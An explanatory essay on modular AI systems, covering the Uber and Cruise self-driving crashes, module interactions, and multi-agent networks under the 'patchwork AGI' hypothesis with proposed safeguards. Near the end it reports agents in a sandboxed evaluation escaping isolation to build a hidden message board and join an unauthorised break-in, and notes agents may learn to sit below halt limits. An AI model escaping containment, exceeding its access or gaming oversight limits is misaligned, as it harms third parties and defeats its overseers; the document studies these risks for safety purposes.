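| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Two rules made the predictions poor. First, the software gave each object a goal based on its label. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Second, whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

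An invented example shows what the software lost under the second rule. Suppose a person is 6 metres from the car's lane, 4.5 metres away one second later, and 3 metres away one second after that. Anyone with all three readings would expect the person to reach the lane in two more seconds. If the label changes at the third reading, the software has only one position, so it can't calculate the person's movement.

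A consistent label would not have been enough if it was wrong. Whenever the software labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough to build up some history, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane. It might have predicted the crossing if it had continuously labelled her a pedestrian, but it had no explicit goal for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The situation was predictable, and the gap in the software was a design choice. Uber's test drivers told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and the company trained its drivers to watch for them.

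With 1.5 seconds left, the planner planned a path to the right of the "unknown object". That path became impossible 0.3 seconds later, and the software detected an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second, which Uber called *action suppression*. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing, so the delay gave the software time to check that the danger was real and the driver time to take over. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, as it did here 0.2 seconds before the impact.

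Some rough arithmetic shows how much these limits mattered. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v stops in a distance of

d = v² / (2 × a)

Uber's software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, which gives a stopping distance of 26.6 metres. Police calculated that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which gives 20.7 metres, so full braking might just have stopped it in time if the brakes had taken hold instantly. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its own maximum. If Uber had removed only the one-second delay, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph.

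The Volvo that Uber had modified came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. It was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so the results probably overstate the system's performance, but they suggest that a much simpler module could have prevented her death.

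The car also had a safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road, because she was distracted by a television show streaming on her phone. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

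The NTSB also found that Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to guard against their growing inattention contributed to the crash. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no safety division and rarely checked the videos of its drivers. A few months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian, who crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

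Because the car had recorded each module's output, Uber could identify the rules to change. Its new software kept an object's history when the label changed, treated crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible pedestrian goal, and no longer delayed emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the same crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the time of the original impact. This shows that Uber fixed this fault, but it is little evidence of how the software would handle a different unusual situation.

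Testing the perception module alone could easily have missed the problem. The pipeline arithmetic at the start was based only on whether each stage's output was right or wrong, but here the harm also depended on how often the label changed. Two modules could mislabel the same share of objects and still cause very different predictions if only one kept changing its labels.

### The Cruise accident in San Francisco

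On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of an empty robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped. Almost immediately, it drove another 6 metres with her trapped underneath.

Cruise (2024) published a partly redacted review by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. Exponent found no evidence that a hardware failure or software fault had contributed to the harm. The harm came from how the modules worked together in a situation their designers had not prepared them for.

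After a collision, Cruise's software estimated which side of the car had been hit to help decide what the car should do next. A frontal collision with a person should have led to an emergency stop. After a side collision, the car would pull over to the outermost lane, which is sensible if stopping in place might cause another crash.

The collision module located the impact using the tracked positions of nearby objects just before contact. By then the woman was so close to the front of the car that the lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. Her tracked position was therefore wrong, and the module placed the impact on the side of the car.

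Even then, the car had no need to move, since it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software didn't treat the position as a place to stop. The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph.

As in Tempe, the perception module had trouble labelling the pedestrian consistently. Cruise had designed its collision module to treat everything other than a motor vehicle as a person, so the inconsistent labels did not affect the car's response after the impact. However, the collision module still needed the pedestrian's correct position.

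A different module finally stopped the car. The woman's body was resisting the movement, and one rear wheel was no longer turning in step with the others. The software treated the mismatch as a mechanical problem and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet (about 30 metres). Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not track them, so they did not affect the car's plan.

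Whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her at all is disputed. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have. Koopman points to Exponent's calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented the collision. She landed in the robotaxi's lane at that moment, so the car would have had to react instantly. It did not send a braking command until half a second later.

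Already 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the planner compared each path only with the robotaxi's own, and did not account for the possibility that two other road users might collide and send one of them into the robotaxi's lane.

The second movement is much harder to defend. It was meant as a safety measure, but it caused harm because it was based on a mistaken interpretation of the accident. Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have stopped to investigate. Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for approval from Cruise's remote staff, who connected to it only when it was already moving.

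The sequence was much harder to foresee than a pedestrian crossing the road in Tempe. According to Koopman, Cruise employees called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". He replies that a robotaxi must expect other people to cause dangerous situations and respond reasonably to nearly all of them. A large fleet will meet many situations that are each too unlikely for anyone to list as a test.

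Cruise then recalled its software. The recall notice, reproduced in Consumer Recalls USA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash*, names the "Collision Detection Subsystem" as the part that could wrongly make a car pull over. Supporters of modular design would hope for a recall that names one subsystem. But the wrong decision also depended on the lidar's view, the tracked position and the map, and other modules may rely on the same flawed information.

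Readable records also help outsiders only if the company shares what they show. More than 100 Cruise employees had learned about the dragging before the company met officials the next day, according to the law firm that investigated for Cruise. In its first meetings with state and federal regulators, Cruise did not point out the dragging. Staff played or tried to play a full video and expected officials to notice the dragging themselves, but a poor internet connection disrupted some of the showings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later.

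### When a better module makes the car worse

Engineers can replace a weak module with a better one, but the rest of the system may depend on the old module's mistakes. Suppose a distance module always reads 10% short, so an object 30 metres away appears to be at 27. Engineers find in test drives that the car should begin braking at 30 metres, so they set the braking module to react when the reading falls to 27. Another team then corrects the distance module. The reading now falls to 27 only when the object is 27 metres away, so the car begins braking 3 metres too late.

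Engineers can fix this by adjusting the braking module again. Other cases are harder to fix. Suppose one module estimates the car's own position and another estimates the position of the car ahead. Both always have the same error, which drifts between 2 metres too far forward and 2 metres too far back. The errors cancel out, so the calculated gap between the cars is always right. If engineers make the first module perfect, the calculated gap becomes wrong by up to 2 metres, and no fixed adjustment can correct it because the error keeps changing.

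Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call it a *self-defeating improvement* when one model gets better but a later one gets worse, even after retraining. They demonstrated this in a system like one a self-driving car might use. One model estimates distances from a pair of cameras, and its output goes to two detectors, one for cars and one for pedestrians.

The distance model measures how many pixels an object shifts between the left and right pictures. The distance is a constant divided by that shift. If the constant is 400, an object 10 metres away shifts by 40 pixels and an object 40 metres away by 10. An error of one pixel therefore has very different effects:

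400 / 39 ≈ 10.3 metres, instead of 10

400 / 9 ≈ 44.4 metres, instead of 40

Wu and colleagues trained one version of the model to reduce errors in metres, which made it concentrate on distant objects, and a second version to reduce errors in pixels. The second had a lower average pixel error, 1.21 compared with 1.28. They then trained the detectors separately on each version's output. The table shows how accurately the detectors located objects in three dimensions, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is better.

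| Detector | First distance model | "Improved" distance model | True distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

Three of the four scores fell. The fourth hardly changed, but the same detector lost about 2 points when the team scored it on a view from above. The losses for cars are only about one point each. The last column shows that more accurate distances can help a lot, so the scores fell because of where the new model was more accurate.

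The team attributes the result for cars to most of them being far away. The new model had a lower pixel error on average, but its error fell only within 20 metres, from 1.32 to 1.21. Beyond that, at the distances that mattered most for detecting cars, it rose from about 1.1 to 1.2.

The pedestrian result is stranger, because the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new distance model was more accurate. But the detectors had trained on pedestrians at every distance, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the less accurate data about distant ones made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, both designs did better with the new distance model than with the old one. However, Point-RCNN's score rose only to 34.2, about the same as before any of the improvements.

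The study used one set of road scenes and only two distance models, so it can't show how often this happens in real cars. But it does show that a module's score when tested alone is a poor reason to install it, so engineers need to test the whole system again after every update.

### End-to-end driving and hybrids

An end-to-end model replaces the pipeline with one network that learns to turn sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking. Nobody has to decide in advance which labels to use or what each stage passes to the next. Such a network could respond to the woman in Tempe as something moving into its path, whether or not it could classify her. Training adjusts every layer to improve the driving, so the early layers have no separate training objective such as low pixel error.

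Wu and colleagues agree that training connected models together can resolve some self-defeating improvements, but doubt that it always will. Later tasks can have conflicting needs, and companies often can't train all their models together for technical reasons. A network without the interfaces could also fail in a rare event like the one in Tempe if its training contained few people pushing bicycles across dark roads.

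The main drawback of a purely end-to-end car is that nobody can inspect the steps between sensing and driving. The Tempe investigation relied on a record of how the software had classified the woman and where it had predicted she would go. With an end-to-end car, investigators would have the sensor data and the car's movements, with only the network's internal numbers to connect them. They could replay the scene with small changes to find out what affects the outcome. But engineers would have no rule to correct, so they would probably have to add training examples and then check that the new version had not become worse at something else.

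Developers can also combine the two designs by training a network as a whole but having it output a list of objects for engineers to read. Robots with separate reasoning and movement models similarly pass on an instruction that people can check. As with learned world models, though, the network may not use the list when it drives, so the list may be right while the driving is wrong.

Another option is to use a learned network for one stage of a pipeline, as Cruise did in its car. Exponent describes the car's prediction module as an "end-to-end deep learning-based" model, which received tracked objects and information about the scene and produced likely paths. Engineers could read those paths but not the reasons for them.

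Koopman describes a crash in which a Nissan hit a pedestrian after she had walked across a robotaxi's lane on a crosswalk. During the 2.6 seconds she was in that lane, the robotaxi more than doubled its speed, because its network predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman argues that the car's behaviour was inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers to slow down for people on a crosswalk. In a hybrid, engineers can add a rule to the planner that makes the car slow down whenever a pedestrian is on the crosswalk ahead, because the car's list of objects includes pedestrians. A purely end-to-end car has no such list for the rule to use.

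Developers can also run a simple emergency braking system alongside the main driving system, whatever the main system's design. After the Tempe crash, Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking system switched on while its own software was driving. Engineers had to move Uber's radars to a different frequency and decide which system would control the brakes when both issued emergency commands. The backup can prevent a collision even if nobody knows why the main system failed, but the rule for choosing between the two systems adds another interface to test.

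## Networks of specialised agents and the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis

The engineers of a self-driving car decide in advance which modules it has and what each one passes on. The agents in a network can decide this while they work, for example by finding another agent with the right skill and sending it part of the job. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that general intelligence may first appear in such a network, even if none of its members has it. They call this the *patchwork AGI* hypothesis, where AGI means a system that can do any task people routinely do.

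The argument, from a team at Google DeepMind, is largely economic. The most capable model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses often choose cheaper models that are good enough, which encourages developers to build many specialised agents. Shared standards such as Agent2Agent help agents from different developers communicate and use each other's skills. The network could become general gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduced a much better *orchestrator*, the agent or program that assigns tasks.

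### A financial report by four agents

The paper's example is a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the request. Agent B searches for market news and the company's filings. Agent C reads the filings and extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D writes and runs code that looks for trends in those figures, using the market news as context. Agent A then combines everything into a summary. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the network can do financial analysis, which none of the agents can do alone.

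That conclusion depends on which agents have which tools. The paper allows the members of a network to be copies of one model. If A, B, C and D were copies of a general model, a single copy with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code could attempt the whole report. Each member would then lack the network's ability only because a developer had divided the tools among them.

Tomašev and colleagues propose recognising a patchwork AGI by checking whether a network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, in enough areas of thinking to count as general. This combines the joint-task test with the breadth test, though they do not say how many areas are enough. They also suggest watching for groups of agents that keep working together and exchange a lot of information, because a general system might form in such a group without anyone planning it.

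Under this criterion, a network would stop qualifying if one member improved until it could do every task alone, even though the network had lost no ability. The hypothesis is therefore mainly a claim about whether a general network or a general model comes first.

### Minsky's society and Drexler's services

The idea that unintelligent parts can form an intelligent whole is much older. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky described the mind as made of simple parts, which he called agents. One of his examples is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder relies on Add, which uses Find, Get and Put to locate a block, pick it up and place it on top. Builder only switches other agents on and off, but the whole group seems to know how to build towers. Minsky was describing a single mind, so his book offers little guidance on whether agents from competing companies would cooperate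 equally well.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) applies a similar idea to the AI industry, predicting a growing range of "comprehensive AI services" instead of one general agent. Lee's *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (2021) explains that each service delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for example, can stop when it has translated the text.

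Drexler gives several reasons to expect bounded services. AI systems are valuable for the tasks they perform, so he sees no compelling extra value in a general agent. Developers who optimise a system for a task make it more focused on that task. He also thinks the best way to build broad abilities is to combine well-focused ones.

Drexler's account of generality rests on automated research. AI development consists of tasks, so AI can increasingly do it, and the range of AI services can eventually include developing new ones. In the slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), he writes that the "C" in CAIS, for "comprehensive", "does the work of the 'G' in AGI". A fixed set of services would fail Chollet's test of handling new tasks, but a set that could develop the services it lacked might pass.

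A system built for a bounded task can still have broad knowledge. Drexler points out that a translation system, for example, can benefit from extensive knowledge of the world. Copies of one large language model could therefore count as services if each had a specific job and a clear stopping point. Many of today's agent networks consist of such copies, so their successes provide little evidence about whether separately trained specialists can together form a generalist.

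### The case for a single model

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument against designs of this kind in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their systems. This helped for a while, but search and learning, which are general methods that could use more computing power, eventually did better. Dividing a financial report among a searcher, a reader and an analyst also builds in a human idea of how to do the job. By Sutton's argument, a model that learns the whole job should overtake such a system as computing gets cheaper.

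Gwern Branwen's essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016) challenges the idea that AI services will stay bounded. A system that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it, so a competitor that lets its system act will be faster. An agent can also learn better, because it can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. Businesses and developers therefore have reasons to remove the bounds. This argument counts against Drexler's prediction more than against the patchwork hypothesis, because the members of a patchwork network are already agents.

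The strongest opposing case combines these arguments with the recent progress of single models. A single model keeps all its information in one place, whereas agents must compress theirs into messages and can lose details. Any advantage from combining today's models may also disappear with the next generation, as it did for some of the physics systems and ensembles described earlier.

Tomašev and colleagues supported their hypothesis partly by pointing to the limits of single models, most of which they said had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In May 2026, the research organisation METR listed Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything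 longer. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the progress somewhat, because the first describes most models and the second describes one of the best. Still, a limit that the paper used to explain why networks might be needed has risen substantially in a few months.

Supporters of networks can reasonably reply that running more agents is itself a way to use more computing power, and that agents can learn how to divide their work instead of following a plan written by engineers. Better models also improve the networks that use them, and a cheap specialist may remain worth using even when a general model could do the same job. But better single models make it less likely that a network of limited agents will reach general intelligence first.

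### When a team helps

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. The study tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements, for a total of 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same tools and total computing budget, so a team could not do better just by using more computation.

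The table gives average success rates in per cent. Independent agents never communicate, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In a coordinated team, one agent divides the work and checks the results. In a discussion, the agents work as equals.

| Task | One agent | Independent | Coordinated | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
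| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Software repair | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

The financial tasks closely resemble the DeepMind example. One agent studied news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third the effects on its operations, while a coordinator combined their findings. The coordinated team's success rate was 81% higher in relative terms than the single agent's. But the single agent already completed about a third of these tasks, so the team improved an existing ability rather than creating a new one.

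In Minecraft, a game in which players build things from blocks, every team of agents did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A coordinated team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, but the recipe was instantly available and every agent could see the inventory, so only the third agent did necessary work. Because the steps had to happen in order, dividing them saved no time, and the messages between agents used up part of the budget.

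The equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they may disadvantage teams more than real conditions would. In practice, a network can run many agents at once and use more computing than a single agent could. A better coordinator would also have given the wall to one agent. The Minecraft result therefore shows how dividing a task badly hurts performance, and a network that could recognise tasks better left to one agent would avoid much of that loss.

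Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. If so, improving models would gradually make teams less useful on any fixed set of tasks. The evidence is suggestive but weak. The estimated link between the single agent's success and the effect of extra agents became uncertain when the researchers allowed for having only six sets of tasks. Discussion among agents still helped slightly with office tasks, where the single agent's success rate was already well above 45%.

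### How errors spread through a team

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold among independent agents and 4.4-fold in coordinated teams. These figures are estimates, based on records of what the agents wrote, of the extra work caused by coordination failures. They do not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The 17.2-fold figure is hard to interpret even as a measure of extra work, because independent agents never communicate, and the researchers' separate count of coordination failures found none among them.

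Failed tasks are easier to understand. Averaged over the whole experiment, a single agent failed 53.4% of the time, independent agents 63.0% and coordinated teams 53.7%. The ratios to the single agent are

63.0 / 53.4 ≈ 1.18

53.7 / 53.4 ≈ 1.01

When the agents worked without a coordinator or any discussion, failures rose by about 18%. Adding a coordinator removed nearly all of that increase, but on average the team was still no more reliable than one agent.

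Larger teams also put more effort into coordination. A single agent needed about 7 turns per task and a coordinated team about 28. Extrapolating from small teams, Kim and colleagues estimate that ten agents would need about 157. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, when agents built web applications, each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight and more in larger teams. The best number of agents will depend on the task and the models, but neither result is evidence that adding agents is enough to improve a network.

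The experiment provides little evidence about specialists, because the agents in each main team came from one company's family of models and differed mainly in size and instructions. Kim and colleagues also mixed models in a small test on web research. Coordinated mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made only of the stronger model, while mixed teams that discussed the task scored 2 points higher. These were still general models of different strengths, so the test did not show what happens when each member has knowledge the others lack.

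Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied the causes of failure in seven agent systems, which failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. They identified 14 kinds of failure, in three classes, by analysing 150 records of agents at work, and then used these classes to label a collection of more than 1,600 records:

| Class | Share of failures | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
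| System design | 44% | An agent ignores its role, or has no rule for when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Agents ignore or withhold information |
| Verification | 24% | Nobody checks the result properly |

In one case, an agent did not tell its supervisor which format a username needed. The supervisor did not ask, and the login kept failing. Both agents had the skill to log in, so testing each agent separately would not have revealed the problem.

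Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), argue that better models alone will not prevent all these failures, because even capable people fail in a badly organised company. They tested models from the era of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and newer models may well ask for a missing username format more often. But failures can also come from agents influencing each other. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another team, later agents gave a confident forecast without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence.

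An open market of agents would create further problems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the systems in Cemri and colleagues' study shared a workspace and an orchestrator. Agents with different owners may have private information and separate interests, which can cause failures that have no equivalent in a shared system. An open market is closer to what the patchwork hypothesis describes, and most available measurements do not cover it.

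### How coordination limits a team's size

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) presents an economic model of when groups of people or AI agents outperform their members. The model separates *competence* (skill at the work itself) from *coordination* (the ability to work well with others). Its numbers are illustrative, so the model can clarify the argument but does not predict what real networks will do.

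Suppose a job needs both coding and writing. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, while a writer scores the reverse. Competence is the harmonic mean of the two skills, which gives most weight to the weaker one:

coder alone: 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8

equal mix of coders and writers: 2 / (1/5 + 1/5) = 5

The mixed team averages 5 at each skill, so it has almost three times the competence of any member. This is the clearest theoretical argument for combining specialists. A generalist that scored 3 at both skills would be more competent than either specialist but less competent than the mixed team. A team of its copies, of any size, would still have a competence of 3 because they all have the same strengths and gaps.

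Coordination determines how output changes as the team grows. If L is competence, m the number of members and c their average coordination, then

output per member = L × e^(1.75 × m / (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle factor is the benefit of dividing the work, which levels off as the team grows. The last factor shrinks with size if c is below 1 and grows if c is above 1. With L = 5, the formula gives:

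| Members | Output per member, c = 0.75 | Output per member, c = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.2 | 17.0 |
| 6 | 13.8 | 24.7 |
| 12 | 13.2 | 28.6 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 35.6 |

At c = 0.75, the best team size is six. Two teams of six produce more than one team of twelve, because members of the larger team lose more to coordination than they gain from dividing the work. Above the threshold of c = 1, adding members always raises output per member, so one huge team produces more than many small ones.

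The threshold determines whether a network can keep benefiting from thousands of members or should stay in small groups. It does not determine whether a team can outperform its members. A coder and a writer with coordination of 0.75 already produce 12.2 each, compared with 3.6 for a coder alone. A patchwork AGI might need only a small team for any one task, but it would still have to find the right members among thousands, and the model does not include that search.

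Imas and colleagues think that current AI agents are below the threshold. They report that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents, and that OpenAI's agents easily learn during training to work independently instead of dividing a task. Copies of a model might eventually coordinate very well, because they share weights and can pass on their complete working state. Specialists have a more useful mix of skills but may have more trouble communicating. A network would need both good coordination and a useful mix of skills to gain as much as the model suggests.

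Using the harmonic mean also assumes an advantage for mixed teams, because a weak skill then holds back the whole job. This is realistic for a product that needs both code and instructions, but if customers wanted only code, the writers would add nothing.

### What testing each agent can establish

Testing an agent on its own can show whether it extracts figures correctly, resists malicious instructions and stops when told to. These tests matter because a network of unreliable agents is unlikely to be safe. But an agent that refuses a harmful job may still do a harmless-looking part of it, and other agents may do the rest.

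Like a pipeline, a network needs tests of the whole system, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues. But in an open network, it is unclear which system to test. A market of 1,000 agents allows about 166 million teams of three, and an orchestrator might assemble a given team only once.

Agents can form a network that nobody intended. Imas and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a cybersecurity evaluation found a shared store of software packages and used it to create a message board. They exchanged some 70,000 messages there. They reached false conclusions about how the evaluation would grade them, and about 700 of them took part in an unauthorised break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing one agent in isolation could not have shown this behaviour, because there would have been no message board.

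The incident supports the patchwork argument's safety claim, that groups of agents can do dangerous things that tests of individual members miss. It is not evidence that a network of limited agents can become generally intelligent.

### Who is answerable for a shared mistake

Suppose the company in the financial report had revenue of $4.2 million, which its filing lists as 4,200, in thousands of dollars. Agent C extracts 4,200 but omits the unit. Agent D's code treats the number as millions, so Agent A reports revenue of $4.2 billion. The report is wrong by a factor of a thousand, even though C extracted the right number and D calculated correctly from what it received.

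*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes methods for finding the agent and the step that caused a failure. Some replay the run with one action changed, or deliberately insert faults to learn their effects. In this example, the report would have been right if C had included the unit, D had asked for it, or A had checked the total against the filing. A replay would show these three ways to prevent the mistake, but not who should be liable for it.

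Tomašev and colleagues suggest following company law, which can hold a firm liable as a single entity instead of its individual employees. That works well if one business runs all four agents. It is harder to apply if the agents have four different owners and worked together on only one report, because there may be no firm to sue. They also propose tying every agent's identity to a legal owner and requiring insurance. A shared insurance fund could compensate a customer before anyone decides how to divide the blame.

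### The proposed safeguards

The DeepMind paper proposes four layers of safeguards. The first is a controlled market in which agents have restricted access to the outside world, pay for the costs they impose on others and are halted automatically if activity becomes dangerous. The second sets minimum safety standards for each agent. In the third, people and software monitor the agents, including for signs that a group is becoming generally intelligent. The fourth is a set of outside rules on liability, insurance, concentration of power and international cooperation.

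Tomašev and colleagues argue that such a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators could observe and restrict the messages between agents without understanding what happens inside each one. This is plausible for messages that pass through a controlled market. But in July 2026 the agents created their own channel, and 70,000 messages are too many for people to check as they arrive.

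The paper acknowledges several difficulties. A market is useful only if its agents can affect the real world, but every connection to the outside could also let harm escape. Agents may learn to stay just below any fixed limit that triggers a halt, so the paper recommends keeping some limits secret. Safety checks take time and money, which puts careful developers at a disadvantage unless customers will pay more for certified agents. Somebody also has to run the market's central controls, and a company, a government or the agents themselves could take them over.

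Tomašev and colleagues recognise that using several layers helps most if the layers fail for different reasons. But they also suggest that AI judges could decide whether agents have fulfilled their contracts, and that AI systems could help with monitoring. If these judges and monitors use the same model as the agents they check, they may share the agents' mistakes, as the members of an ensemble often do. For example, a judge that also assumed the revenue was in millions would approve the report.
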